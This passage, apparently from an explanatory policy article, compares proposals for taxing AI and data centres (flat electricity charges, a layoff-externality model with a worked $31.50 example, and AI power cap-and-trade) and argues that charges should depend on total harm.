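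Other proposals use a flat rate. Thomson Reuters reports that a bill by Representative Andrea Salinas would charge large data centres 1 cent per kilowatt-hour and raise a projected $1.76 billion a year. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which Osmonbekov also describes, would give the public a share of the companies but wouldn't change the cost of the next decision.

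*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) contains the economic model closest to Pigou's rule. A firm that automates a task saves on wages, but the displaced worker spends less, and other firms bear most of the lost sales. Suppose the task paid $100, the worker replaces 30% of that income, and workers spend half of their income on the industry's products. The industry loses $35 in sales. If it has ten equal firms, the one that automates loses only $3.50, so the correct charge is the $31.50 lost by the other nine.

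The charge stays at $31.50 whether firms have automated 5% of tasks or 50%, because the model assumes that each displaced worker reduces spending by the same amount. If new jobs became harder to find as more people lost theirs, the harm would be convex and the charge would have to rise as total automation increased. The main version of the model also assumes that wages don't change and that firms' owners spend nothing on the industry's products, so the figure is an illustration and not a rate to put into law.

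Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose tradable allowances for the power that companies use to run AI models. Companies that use less power per calculation could sell their spare allowances. The aims are to cut emissions and help smaller firms compete. But each company's allowance would grow with the amount of computing it does, so the scheme wouldn't set a fixed limit on total power use. In their model, the price of an allowance adds to the cost of each calculation, much as a tax would.

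| Proposal | What people pay for | Main harm it addresses | Does the rate depend on total AI use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casar bill | Tokens or AI revenue | Lost jobs | No, it depends on unemployment |
| Salinas bill | Data centre electricity | Burdens from data centres | No |
| Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas | Automated tasks | Lost consumer spending | No, because harm is linear |
| Bornstein and Bedi | Power for running AI | Energy use and emissions | Only through the market price of allowances |

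None of the four puts a price on lost human skill, shared errors or weaker control over institutions. Faivre and Cen discuss graduated taxes, whose rates rise as the taxed activity grows. But if each company's rate depended only on its own use, ten small companies could pay less than one large company for the same total harm. When harm depends on the total, everyone making the same kind of decision should face the same rate, and that rate should rise for all of them when any one delegates more.
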